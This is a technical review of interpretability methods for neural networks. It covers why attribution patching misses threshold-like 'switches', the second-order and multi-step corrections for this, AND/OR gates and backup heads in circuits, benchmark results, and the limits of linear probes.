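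Kramár and colleagues check for components that a shortlist may have missed by patching random subsets of the rest. Each component enters a subset with a fixed probability, and one forward pass measures the effect of patching the whole subset. After sampling many subsets, they estimate a component's own effect by subtracting the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the shortlist. In one test with a shortlist of 1,024 components, this limit fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early in the sampling.

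The diagnostic suits switches because it makes full-sized changes and uses no gradient. A saturated component changes the output whenever it is in the patched subset, even if the curve is flat at the clean value. The diagnostic's weakness is that it assumes patching a set of components gives about the sum of their individual effects. Two components that feed the same switch can violate this assumption.

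### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to repair the estimates themselves. They expand the true effect of changing an activation a by δ as a Taylor series:

true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, so the second term measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the path.

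Differentiating a second time gives the product Hδ directly, without writing out the enormous Hessian H. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate gives the corrected one. On the three models that Zhang and Wang timed, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching. They compute the product for all components together and then read off each component's share. Each share therefore also includes interactions with the other components, which don't arise when only one component changes.

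The same product gives a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

The linear estimate is probably accurate when R is small, but when R is near 1, curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. Zhang and Wang suggest computing R for every component and correcting only those with R above a limit, such as 0.3.

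For large patches, they also offer a multi-step version that divides the path from a to a + δ into K equal steps, computes the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each step, and adds the results. If L₃ is finite, the largest possible remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The two switches show how this works when x moves from 1 to 0. The table includes integrated gradients with ten midpoint steps, which requires ten backward passes, the same number as five second-order steps.

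| Estimate of the change | Soft switch, k = 20 | Hard switch, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First order | −0.001 | −7 × 10^(−42) |
| One second-order step | −0.010 | −8 × 10^(−40) |
| Five second-order steps | −0.86 | −2 × 10^(−7) |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | −0.998 | −0.002 |
| True change | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reliability score R | 10 | 100 |

One second-order step makes the estimate ten times larger but still misses 99% of the effect. The curvature at x = 1 is nearly as small as the slope, so neither indicates the drop at 0.5. Five steps miss the hard switch but detect the soft one, because two of them start at 0.6 and 0.4, inside or close to the soft switch's transition.

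The score does much better than the single-step correction. On the plateau of a sigmoid, R is about k|δ|/2 because slope and curvature shrink in proportion, so it is far above 0.3 for both switches. It still greatly underestimates the error for the soft switch, which is about 1,100 times the first-order estimate rather than 10 times. But it can flag a component for activation patching regardless of rank, so it may catch false negatives that a shortlist misses.

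R can also miss a large error in the first-order estimate. At x = 0.5 the curve is steepest and its curvature is zero, so R = 0, but for a move to x = 0 the estimate is −2.5 and the true change is −0.5. Verification would catch this error because it is an overestimate. A high R isn't proof of a switch either. If x moves only from 1 to 0.9, R is 1.0 for the soft switch, but the output changes by just 0.0003.

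### Results on language models

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged the estimation errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "greater than" task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and in the factual task it predicts the next word of a factual statement.

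| Model and task | First order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2, greater than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too costly |

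In Zhang and Wang's tests, one second-order step lowered the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where it more than doubled the error. They explain that the patches there are too large for a single Taylor step. The soft switch can produce the same overshoot if x starts near the threshold. When x moves from 0.6 to 0, the true change is −0.88, the first-order estimate is −1.26, and one second-order step gives −7.0.

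Using five steps only partly corrected the error in this case, and integrated gradients left an error of similar size. In this experiment, integrated gradients moved one attention head at a time along its own path, so with enough steps the sum should equal the true effect. Yet the error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. A transition may be too narrow for 35 steps to resolve, or the two calculations may differ in some way, such as rounding. Plotting the response curves for those heads would help to decide between these explanations.

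On GPT-2, the correction changed which heads would make a shortlist. Head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) detects repeated tokens, a step in solving IOI. It ranks 7th of the 144 heads by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, so the flag would have identified it. With a circuit size of 20 heads, the corrected ranking recovered all 20, while attribution patching recovered 19. L4H11 is a false negative in a trained network, though Zhang and Wang don't show that a switch caused the error.

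They also tested how well the flag detects estimates with errors above 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. With a limit of 0.3, it caught 89% of these bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had one. Since it flagged 40% of all components, these figures imply that about 16% of the estimates were bad. A flagged component was therefore more than twice as likely as a random one to have a bad estimate, but many components would still need patching. The limit may also need adjusting between experiments. In another run on the same model, a limit of 0.3 flagged just 7.0% of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by only 10.1%.

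### The smoothness assumption

The error bounds hold only if M is twice continuously differentiable along the path, with a finite L₃. GELU and softmax meet this condition, and so do the usual normalisation layers unless the quantity they divide by reaches zero. A ReLU violates it at its kink, and a router that picks the top experts violates it more severely, because the output itself can jump. Neither extra integration steps nor extra second-order steps can recover a jump, because the gradient and curvature are both zero on either side. Zhang and Wang set R to infinity whenever the first-order estimate is exactly zero, so the jump would still be flagged, but so would every component that truly has no effect.

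A steep switch can satisfy the assumption and still make the guarantee useless. For f, L₃ equals k³/8, which is 1,000 for the soft switch and 1,000,000 for the hard one. When x moves from 1 to 0, the bound on the remainder is 167 for the soft switch, even though its output never changes by more than 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take 41 steps for the soft switch and 1,291 for the hard one, although fewer are often enough in practice.

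L₃ is also hard to measure. Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at the beginning, middle and end of each path. The resulting error limit held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. On the soft switch, the curvature is close to zero at all three points, so the estimated L₃ is 0.036 instead of 1,000. The estimated error limit would be 0.006, but the actual error after one second-order step is 0.99. The GPT-2 cases where the limit failed were mostly in the first layer, and their response curves would be worth plotting.

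### Local fixes and later layers

Zhang and Wang argue that the main error in attribution patching comes from the network's later response rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component, and that local fixes such as AtP\* are therefore structurally incomplete. They are right about what AtP\* covers. It recomputes one softmax and linearises everything after it, so a saturated neuron three layers later can still hide the effect.

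The evidence that local curvature matters little is weaker. For neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the activation function with the curvature of the whole network's output and found almost no correlation (r = 0.04). But the chain rule multiplies the local curvature by the gradient of M with respect to the neuron's output, which their formula for the local correction omits. That gradient varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be near zero even if the activation function caused the whole error.

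However, when they patched neurons in Pythia-410M just before the activation function, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2%, compared with 4.3% when they patched just after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the error for these neurons seems to come from the neuron's own activation function. Pythia-2.8B shows the same pattern, with 35.4% before and 6.2% after. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to patch neurons after the activation function for this reason.

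The main results table also doesn't show whether AtP\* is worse, because Zhang and Wang leave it out on the grounds that it works at a different granularity. They score each attention head's output, after the softmax, while AtP\*'s softmax correction applies to queries and keys. An appendix does compare the methods on Pythia-410M, where the median error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with the second-order correction. However, Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP\*, and their description of it differs from the original. They describe linearising the softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute it exactly. They also describe dropping gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas GradDrop blocks gradients through each layer in turn.

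The two approaches seem to complement each other. For a query that feeds a saturated head, the exact softmax gives −1.00 in the soft-switch example, while one second-order step gives −0.010. Only the second-order step helps with gentle curvature in later layers. Neither handles a steep switch in a later layer, which requires many steps along the path or rerunning the model.

### Moving all components together

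Taking many steps for each component requires a lot of compute. Ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate that one task would take about 25 GPU-days. EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to the connections in a circuit, moves all activations from clean to corrupted at the same time, so the number of backward passes depends only on the number of steps.

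Because the path crosses the transitions, EAP-IG can detect switches that a single gradient on a plateau misses. Unlike activation patching, it measures each head's gradient in a network where all the other heads have changed too, so the score includes their interactions. A head can therefore score highly because of a switch that changing that head alone would never trigger.

Two other methods from 2025 modify the attribution rule. EAP-GP targets saturation, and RelP replaces attribution patching with "relevance patching". Zhang and Wang say both produce more faithful circuits, but they leave RelP out of their comparison for the same reason they leave out AtP\*. They also describe Guided-AP, which makes a few exact measurements and uses them to learn and correct systematic errors in the remaining estimates.

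### A model where the shortcut fails

How well attribution patching works can depend on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and then restored clean activations one layer at a time. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not statistically significant.

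In π0.5, attribution patching and activation patching disagreed most on the changes of direction. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found clearly negative effects, some of them hundreds of times as large in magnitude. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect as a possible cause.

The sign of the error makes a single simple switch unlikely, because an output that only falls along the path from one activation to the other can't have a positive slope at the start. A small positive estimate with a large negative effect requires either a response that rises before it falls or an average over examples that behave differently. Directional words aren't the whole problem, because the correlation was still only 0.097 without them. Wulff and Cangelosi did not plot response curves, so the threshold remains a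 hypothesis. The comparison shows that a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even when both do the same job.

### Where an attention head switches

For attention, the position of the threshold follows from the softmax. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) consider a head that gives a small share of its attention, α, to some position. If the score of that position rises by s while the other scores stay fixed, the new share is

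new share = sigmoid(s − log((1 − α)/α))

For small α, the threshold is therefore close to log(1/α). A position with 0.1% of the attention needs a rise of about 6.9 to reach half. A rise of 3.9 brings it to only about 5%, and a rise of 9.9 brings it to 95%. For the rise of 9.9, a linear estimate predicts an increase of just one percentage point.

Unlike patching between two points, this locates the threshold. Researchers can read α from one ordinary forward pass and compare log(1/α) with the rise in score that a patch would cause. If the rise is well below log(1/α), the head will hardly react. If the rise is close to log(1/α) or above it, they should recompute the softmax.

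Tanyel and Ayvaz derived the result to explain a different error, in which patching appears to find too much. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in activation space and patches only the part of the activation along it. The direction is usually trained to produce a larger change in the output. At 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six small language models, patching along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the entire residual stream at the same location.

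Patching part of an activation change can affect the output more than patching all of it, if the remaining part has the opposite effect. Suppose the full change in activation is (1, 0) and the output has a slope of 1 in each coordinate. Patching everything changes the output by 1. Patching along a direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and the remaining part contributes −0.207. This happens because patching along the learned direction also changes the second coordinate, which was the same for both inputs.

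If that second coordinate feeds an attention score, the learned patch can push a head across its threshold even though the full patch leaves the score unchanged. When Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a film review, patching the whole activation at one verb moved the answer by 9% of the total difference between the two reviews, while patching the learned direction moved it by 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights in all later layers, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9%.

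So a learned patch can activate a switch that the network doesn't use on those inputs. An easy way to check for this is to compare the patch's effect with that of the full patch at the same location. But the formula for the threshold doesn't fully explain the film-review example. The result about learned directions applies to the first layer that reads the patched activation, and no head in that layer raised its attention to the verb by more than 0.02. The large rise that Tanyel and Ayvaz show happened in a later layer, where several components could have contributed to the score.

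## Switches built from several parts: AND gates, OR gates and backups

The corrections to attribution patching are all meant to reproduce the effect of patching one component at a time. But if a switch depends on several components together, that effect can be zero for a component that matters, even when it is measured exactly.

Suppose two components feed the same unit, and each is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table covers AND gates, OR gates and a graded case, the ADDER gate, which outputs the sum of its inputs.

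| Gate | Clean run, (1, 1) | One input patched | Corrupted run, (0, 0) | Effect of noising one input | Effect of denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Noising exposes both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

The AND and OR gates are the same switch with different thresholds. Both respond to the sum of their inputs, which is 2 in the clean run, 1 after a single patch and 0 in the corrupted run. The AND gate's threshold lies between 1 and 2, and the OR gate's lies between 0 and 1. Noising one input of the OR gate only lowers the sum from 2 to 1, which is still above the threshold, so the output doesn't change. This is saturation again, on a larger scale.

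Neither noising nor denoising one input at a time detects a unit that needs two of its three inputs. The unit stays on when one input is noised, because two remain, and stays off when one is denoised, because it then has only one. All six single-component effects are therefore zero. In general, if a unit needs t of its n inputs, noising single inputs detects them only when t = n, and denoising only when t = 1.

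*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model in which several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision. Patching the signal into any one component flips the decision, but ablating any one (removing its contribution) leaves the decision unchanged. The two effects depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other without further assumptions.

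### The cost of patching components together

Patching several components at once would address this, but the number of runs grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each head alone takes 144 runs per prompt pair, patching every pair of heads takes 10,296, and patching every group of three takes 487,344. There are about 2 × 10^43 possible subsets. Patching pairs is enough for a two-input OR gate, but an OR gate with four inputs stays on until all four change. Second-order estimates don't avoid the problem. Zhang and Wang note that measuring all pairwise interactions among n components would take on the order of n² computations.

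Where joint noising is feasible, researchers can identify the gate by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. For the OR gate, the single effects are both 0 and the joint effect is −1, so the joint effect is larger in magnitude than the sum. For the AND gate, the single effects and the joint effect are all −1, so the joint effect is half the sum. For the ADDER gate, the joint effect equals the sum.

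*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) made this comparison for the first four feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small on the "greater than" task, using 1,000 prompt pairs. The third layer showed the OR-like pattern with both the second and the fourth. In each of these two pairs, removing one layer made the other matter more. The other four pairs did not show this pattern.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model of gene activity in cells by ablating features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model, had extracted from its activations. An earlier study in the same project had found that the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects for all 20 pairs of features, with a median "redundancy ratio" of 0.74. The new study tested all seven combinations in each of eight groups of three features and concluded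 that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated. The word "redundancy" may be misleading, because backups make the joint effect larger than the sum. An AND gate produces a smaller joint effect, as do two steps in series or an output that cannot fall any further.

### Sorting the connections of a trained model

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the truth table to sort the connections in a circuit by gate type. They run a circuit-discovery method once with noising and once with denoising. If only noising finds a connection, they count it as part of an AND gate. If only denoising finds it, they count it as part of an OR gate, and if both find it, they count it as part of an ADDER gate.

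This work was motivated by the difference between two standards for circuits, faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is faithful if it can do the task alone, with everything outside it set to corrupted values. It is complete if the rest of the model can't do the task without it. A faithful circuit needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate, because one is enough to turn the gate on. Completeness reverses these requirements, so the circuit needs every input of an OR gate but only one of an AND gate. A search for the smallest faithful circuit therefore discards backups by design.

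The number of OR inputs a search keeps depends on the method. ACDC removes connections one at a time and makes each removal permanent if the effect is small. It removes the first input of an OR gate, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. Which input it keeps therefore depends on the order of the search. EdgePruning learns a mask over all connections and also tends to keep one input, but which one depends on the mask's starting values. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact, so it finds neither input.

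To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For connections labelled AND, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For ADDER connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. These results support the labels, at least on average.

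The study doesn't establish how common each gate is. With ACDC, the three types appear in nearly equal numbers. EAP and EdgePruning find far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also finds few AND connections. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to the search methods. The balance between AND and OR may also come partly from their procedure, which matches the noising and denoising circuits in size because ADDER connections otherwise end up in the wrong group. When two sets are the same size, each has the same number of members that the other lacks, so the matching would produce equal counts of AND and OR connections whatever the network contains.

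Combining both directions improved completeness. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections on three tasks, and removing the combined circuit hurt the model more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On IOI with 1,000 connections, two noising-only circuits from different random seeds differed in more connections than two combined circuits did: about 22 more with ACDC, 90 more with EdgePruning and 5 more with EAP. Faithfulness improved with EAP but otherwise hardly changed. Chen and colleagues concede that the contribution is therefore mostly theoretical.

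An AND label doesn't imply a threshold, which limits what the method can show about switches. The label describes the output only when each input is 0 or 1, not at values in between. The product x₁x₂ has the same truth table as an AND gate, but with x₂ fixed at 1, its output rises linearly with x₁. Transformers routinely compute products, for example when they multiply attention weights by values.

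The other problem is that gradients can greatly underestimate the effect of a sharp gate. Chen and colleagues demonstrate their method on a small transformer whose AND gate is ReLU(s − 1) and whose OR gate is 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of two inputs. Each gate is flat on only one side, so the combined version of EAP, which adds the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, always gets one useful gradient. The soft AND and OR gates from the input-attribution examples are flat at both ends. For either gate, the two slopes add up to about 0.0009, although the true effect of patching in the right direction is 1.00. Running both directions therefore fixes the logical blind spot but not the saturation error.

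The two-of-three unit also remains a blind spot. Chen and colleagues state that the three gates can represent any circuit, and a two-of-three rule can be written as an OR of three ANDs, but a network can compute the rule in a single unit, without separate components for the ANDs. Exact patching then gives every input a score of zero in both directions. ACDC would do better, keeping two of the three inputs.

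### Backups and self-repair

In Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits, AND gates usually joined components with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests that components joined by an OR gate are interchangeable. Some components are backups that become active only when another component fails. A backup is threshold-like if it stays inactive until the other component's contribution drops below some level.

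Suppose a primary component contributes p to the output, with p = 1 in the clean run, and a backup contributes sigmoid(20(0.5 − p)). The total is 1.00 in the clean run, 1.00 if either component alone is removed, and 0 if both are. A graded backup that contributes 1 − p gives the same four totals to two decimals. An experimenter can tell the two backups apart only by partly weakening the primary. At p = 0.75, the switch-like backup contributes only 0.007 and the total falls to 0.76, while the graded backup contributes 0.25 and keeps the total at 1.

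Researchers call this compensation self-repair. An early example is the IOI circuit, where "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate them, backup heads take over, and other heads that normally lower the name's score lower it less. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups to form. They also found late feed-forward layers that lower the score of the most likely next token.

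Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found imperfect, noisy self-repair in several model families. They traced it partly to the normalisation step. Removing a component usually shrinks the vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. This compensation is graded and needs no backup component. Another part came from a few neurons that normally erase some of the answer and erase less of it when a head is removed.

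Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, only a little better than chance. The paper's method instead removes the three primary name movers and ranks the other 141 heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows, which raised the AUROC to 0.94. This takes only one further round of single ablations, rather than ablating all 10,296 pairs of heads. The shortcut depends on already knowing which primary heads to remove.

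*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) casts doubt on how much of this is switching. It argues that later heads already act as counterweights to the primary head in the intact model, and that their opposition weakens when the primary head is ablated. Suppose a primary head contributes +1.0 and a later head always writes −0.4 times that amount, for a total of 0.6. Removing the primary head also removes the opposition, so the total falls by 0.6 rather than 1.0. The later head follows the same linear rule throughout, although the smaller drop can look like a backup repairing 40% of the damage. On IOI, all seven heads that fitted the paper's rule for how the response depends on the size of the ablation were counterweights. The paper also treats zeroing an activation and setting it to its average as different doses, so two ablations of the same head can fall on different parts of a response curve.

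*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the first ten heads that retrieve information from the text were removed one by one, the backups' net contribution rose and the opposing heads' suppression fell almost to zero. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads didn't make those backups respond, so the trigger seems to reach them indirectly.

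Layers also correct each other without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. For two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below zero, the expected value.

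They then scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size, in steps of a tenth, and measured how strongly the next layer opposed it. The relationship was close to linear and began to level off only beyond double the normal size. The correction is therefore graded over the ordinary range, and linear tools should describe it fairly well. However, a cosine measures the correction's direction and not its size, so this isn't quite a full response curve. The similarities form two clusters, near −0.2 and +0.1, because of differences between tokens and layers rather than a jump at a threshold. Error correction can also produce plateaus in the output, but detecting them requires a different kind of experiment.

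### Shared attention

An attention head can act as an OR gate without a backup component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. If an experimenter suppresses the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes to 0 only if the experimenter suppresses both scores, which moves the attention to the third position.

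The gradient misses both positions for the same reason. Let s_j be the attention weight on position j, and g_j the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the score a_j is then

∂M/∂a_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Positions with the same g cancel each other, and positions with almost no attention contribute almost nothing. If the scores are 5, 5 and 0, the gradient for the first score is only 0.0017. Lowering that score by 10 changes the output by −0.003, but lowering both of the 5s by 10 changes it by −0.98.

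To see how often this happens, Edin and colleagues looked at the 1% of attention weights that most influenced the output. They counted a case whenever at least two positions had more than 1% of the attention and nearly equal values of g. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they tested, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The counts depend on the cut-offs, which they chose only to get a countable set of examples.

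Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, usually 2, which divides the scores by 2 and spreads the attention more evenly.
- It holds the normalisation factor constant, so that the scaling-up of other components doesn't hide a component's effect.
- It halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input multiply each other. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

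In the example with scores 5, 5 and 0, a temperature of 2 raises the third position's weight from 0.3% to 3.9% and the product of weights in the formula elevenfold, to 0.019. For a sharper head with scores of 20, 20 and 0, the same temperature raises the product from 5 × 10^(−10) to 1 × 10^(−5), which is still negligible compared with a true joint effect of about 1. A fixed temperature therefore helps with moderately saturated heads but does little for the most switch-like ones.

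GIM also assumes that any change affects all the interacting scores. If a change affects only one of two interchangeable positions, the small ordinary gradient is the right answer, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge. They also used input attributions to test what each modification contributes on a question-answering dataset and other tasks. For Gemma-2-2B on the question-answering data, a score for how much the model relied on the highlighted words fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature change, to 0.37 without the frozen normalisation, and to 0.09 without the halving. Most of the improvement in this case came from corrections unrelated to shared attention.

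### Networks with known circuits

To measure how often a method misses a gate, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), circuits known by construction are the clearest ground truth. *Tracr* provides them by compiling programs written in RASP, a small language, directly into transformer weights. The compiled models are useful test cases but look little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share a direction.

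Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic models by training ordinary transformers to copy a known circuit. They patched matching activations in the transformer and the reference circuit, and trained the transformer to give the same output. They also patched activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output, so that only the circuit would compute it. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns a mask over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG came close to ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

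Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined one such IOI model with four tasks on ordinary language models in *MIB*. For the IOI model, whose circuit is known, they reported the AUROC for ranking the circuit's connections above all others. For the ordinary models, they kept a growing share of the top-ranked connections and measured how much of the model's behaviour the resulting circuit reproduced. The distance in the table is the average gap from full reproduction across circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

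| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 on IOI | Distance, Qwen-2.5 on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit, with an AUROC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples because exact patching is slow, and patching each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many together. Both are plausible for the Qwen result. But on the known circuit, noise or hidden OR gates should make true connections look like the others, which would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. True connections instead usually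 ranked lower than the others, so something else probably contributed, such as the way the ranking treats connections with negative effects.

Researchers have continued to use MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants to a community competition made significant gains on the benchmark's other track, partly by using nonlinear projections. That track tests methods for finding the variables a model computes. For circuits, Edin and colleagues use a second MIB score, which is higher when a method finds components that help the model give the right answer. They report that GIM averaged 2.13 on the public test set, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On the distance measure, GIM only matched EAP-IG.

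A score based on behaviour can also favour a circuit that leaves out part of an OR gate. Of two circuits with the same number of connections, one might include both of the gate's inputs, while the other includes only one and uses the remaining connection for something else that adds to the output. The second circuit will score higher on faithfulness even if the first is closer to the real mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench circuits to study this kind of problem, testing whether a score can be higher for the worse of two circuits of equal size.

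None of these benchmarks varies how sharp a mechanism is. InterpBench's training method couldn't guarantee a particular sharpness, because it only sets activations to values that real inputs produce, which fixes the output at those values but not between them. Matuszek and colleagues made the nearest comparison, between saturated and unsaturated final stages, but they tested input attributions on molecules rather than circuit discovery.

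The omission matters because a gate's sharpness alone can determine whether a method works. Noising one of the two inputs to the AND gate sigmoid(k(s − 1.5)) with k = 2 lowers the output by 0.46, and attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.39. With k = 20, the gate is the soft switch again, and attribution patching misses almost the whole effect. Both gates have the same circuit diagram and, with a cut-off of one half, the same truth table. An AUROC of 0.73 for EAP on one known circuit therefore doesn't show what share of switches EAP would find, since it might do much better on gentler gates or much worse on sharper ones.

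## Probes: reading a switch from activations

Patching measures what an activation does to the output. A probe measures only what an experimenter can read from the activation, which is a weaker claim but much cheaper to test. The experimenter runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activation h at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

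score = w · h + b

and answers yes if the score is positive. Training usually means logistic regression, which passes the score through a sigmoid and adjusts w and b until the resulting probabilities fit the labels. A simpler recipe sets w to the average activation of the "yes" examples minus the average of the "no" examples.

High accuracy on held-out inputs means that a flat boundary separates the two groups at this layer, for inputs like these. Training accuracy is weak evidence of this, because the residual stream often has more dimensions than there are training examples, which lets a linear probe fit almost any labels.

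Flat boundaries matter because the next layer can pick up a linearly accessible feature in a single step, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that later layers may never use what a probe can read, and that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. Both problems are easy to reproduce with a switch.

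### A threshold that the probe supplies

Suppose a layer holds a continuous quantity x, between 0 and 1, and nothing in the network has a threshold. The experimenter labels each input by whether x exceeds 0.5. A probe that reads x and subtracts 0.5 classifies every input correctly. A probe could do equally well if the experimenter had set the cut-off at 0.3 or 0.71, because the threshold comes from the labels.

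Logistic regression makes it easier to mistake the probe's threshold for one in the layer. When a boundary separates the examples perfectly and training doesn't penalize large weights, w keeps growing because longer weight vectors make the correct answers more confident. The probe's output is then sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)) with an ever larger k, so it moves from a soft switch toward a hard one even though the layer's activations vary linearly with x.

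Moving the cut-off in the labels is one way to expose this. The table gives the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, assuming that x is evenly spread and that the layer holds the straight line, the soft switch or the hard switch, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Label | Straight line | Soft switch, k = 20 | Hard switch, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above 0.5 | 96% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
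| x above 0.3 | 96% | 91% | 81% |

With a straight-line response, a probe's accuracy doesn't peak at any cut-off. With a hard switch, the difference between 0.3 and 0.45 is erased, so a probe can't recover it through the noise. High accuracy at one cut-off is therefore evidence of a switch only if accuracy is lower at the others. The test requires knowing x for every input.

### A switch that the probe cannot reach

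XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. If the layer holds a and b along separate directions, a linear probe's scores for the four combinations must satisfy

score(1,0) + score(0,1) = score(0,0) + score(1,1)

Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two binary variables, a and b, is on. If the activations encode a and b additively, a linear probe's scores for the two positive combinations have the same sum as its scores for the two negative ones. The first sum should be positive and the second negative, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Logistic regression does worse when the combinations are equally common, because neither a nor b alone is correlated with the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two such variables in 64 dimensions and got a balanced accuracy of 0.501 with a linear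 probe, which is chance, and 1.000 with a quadratic one.

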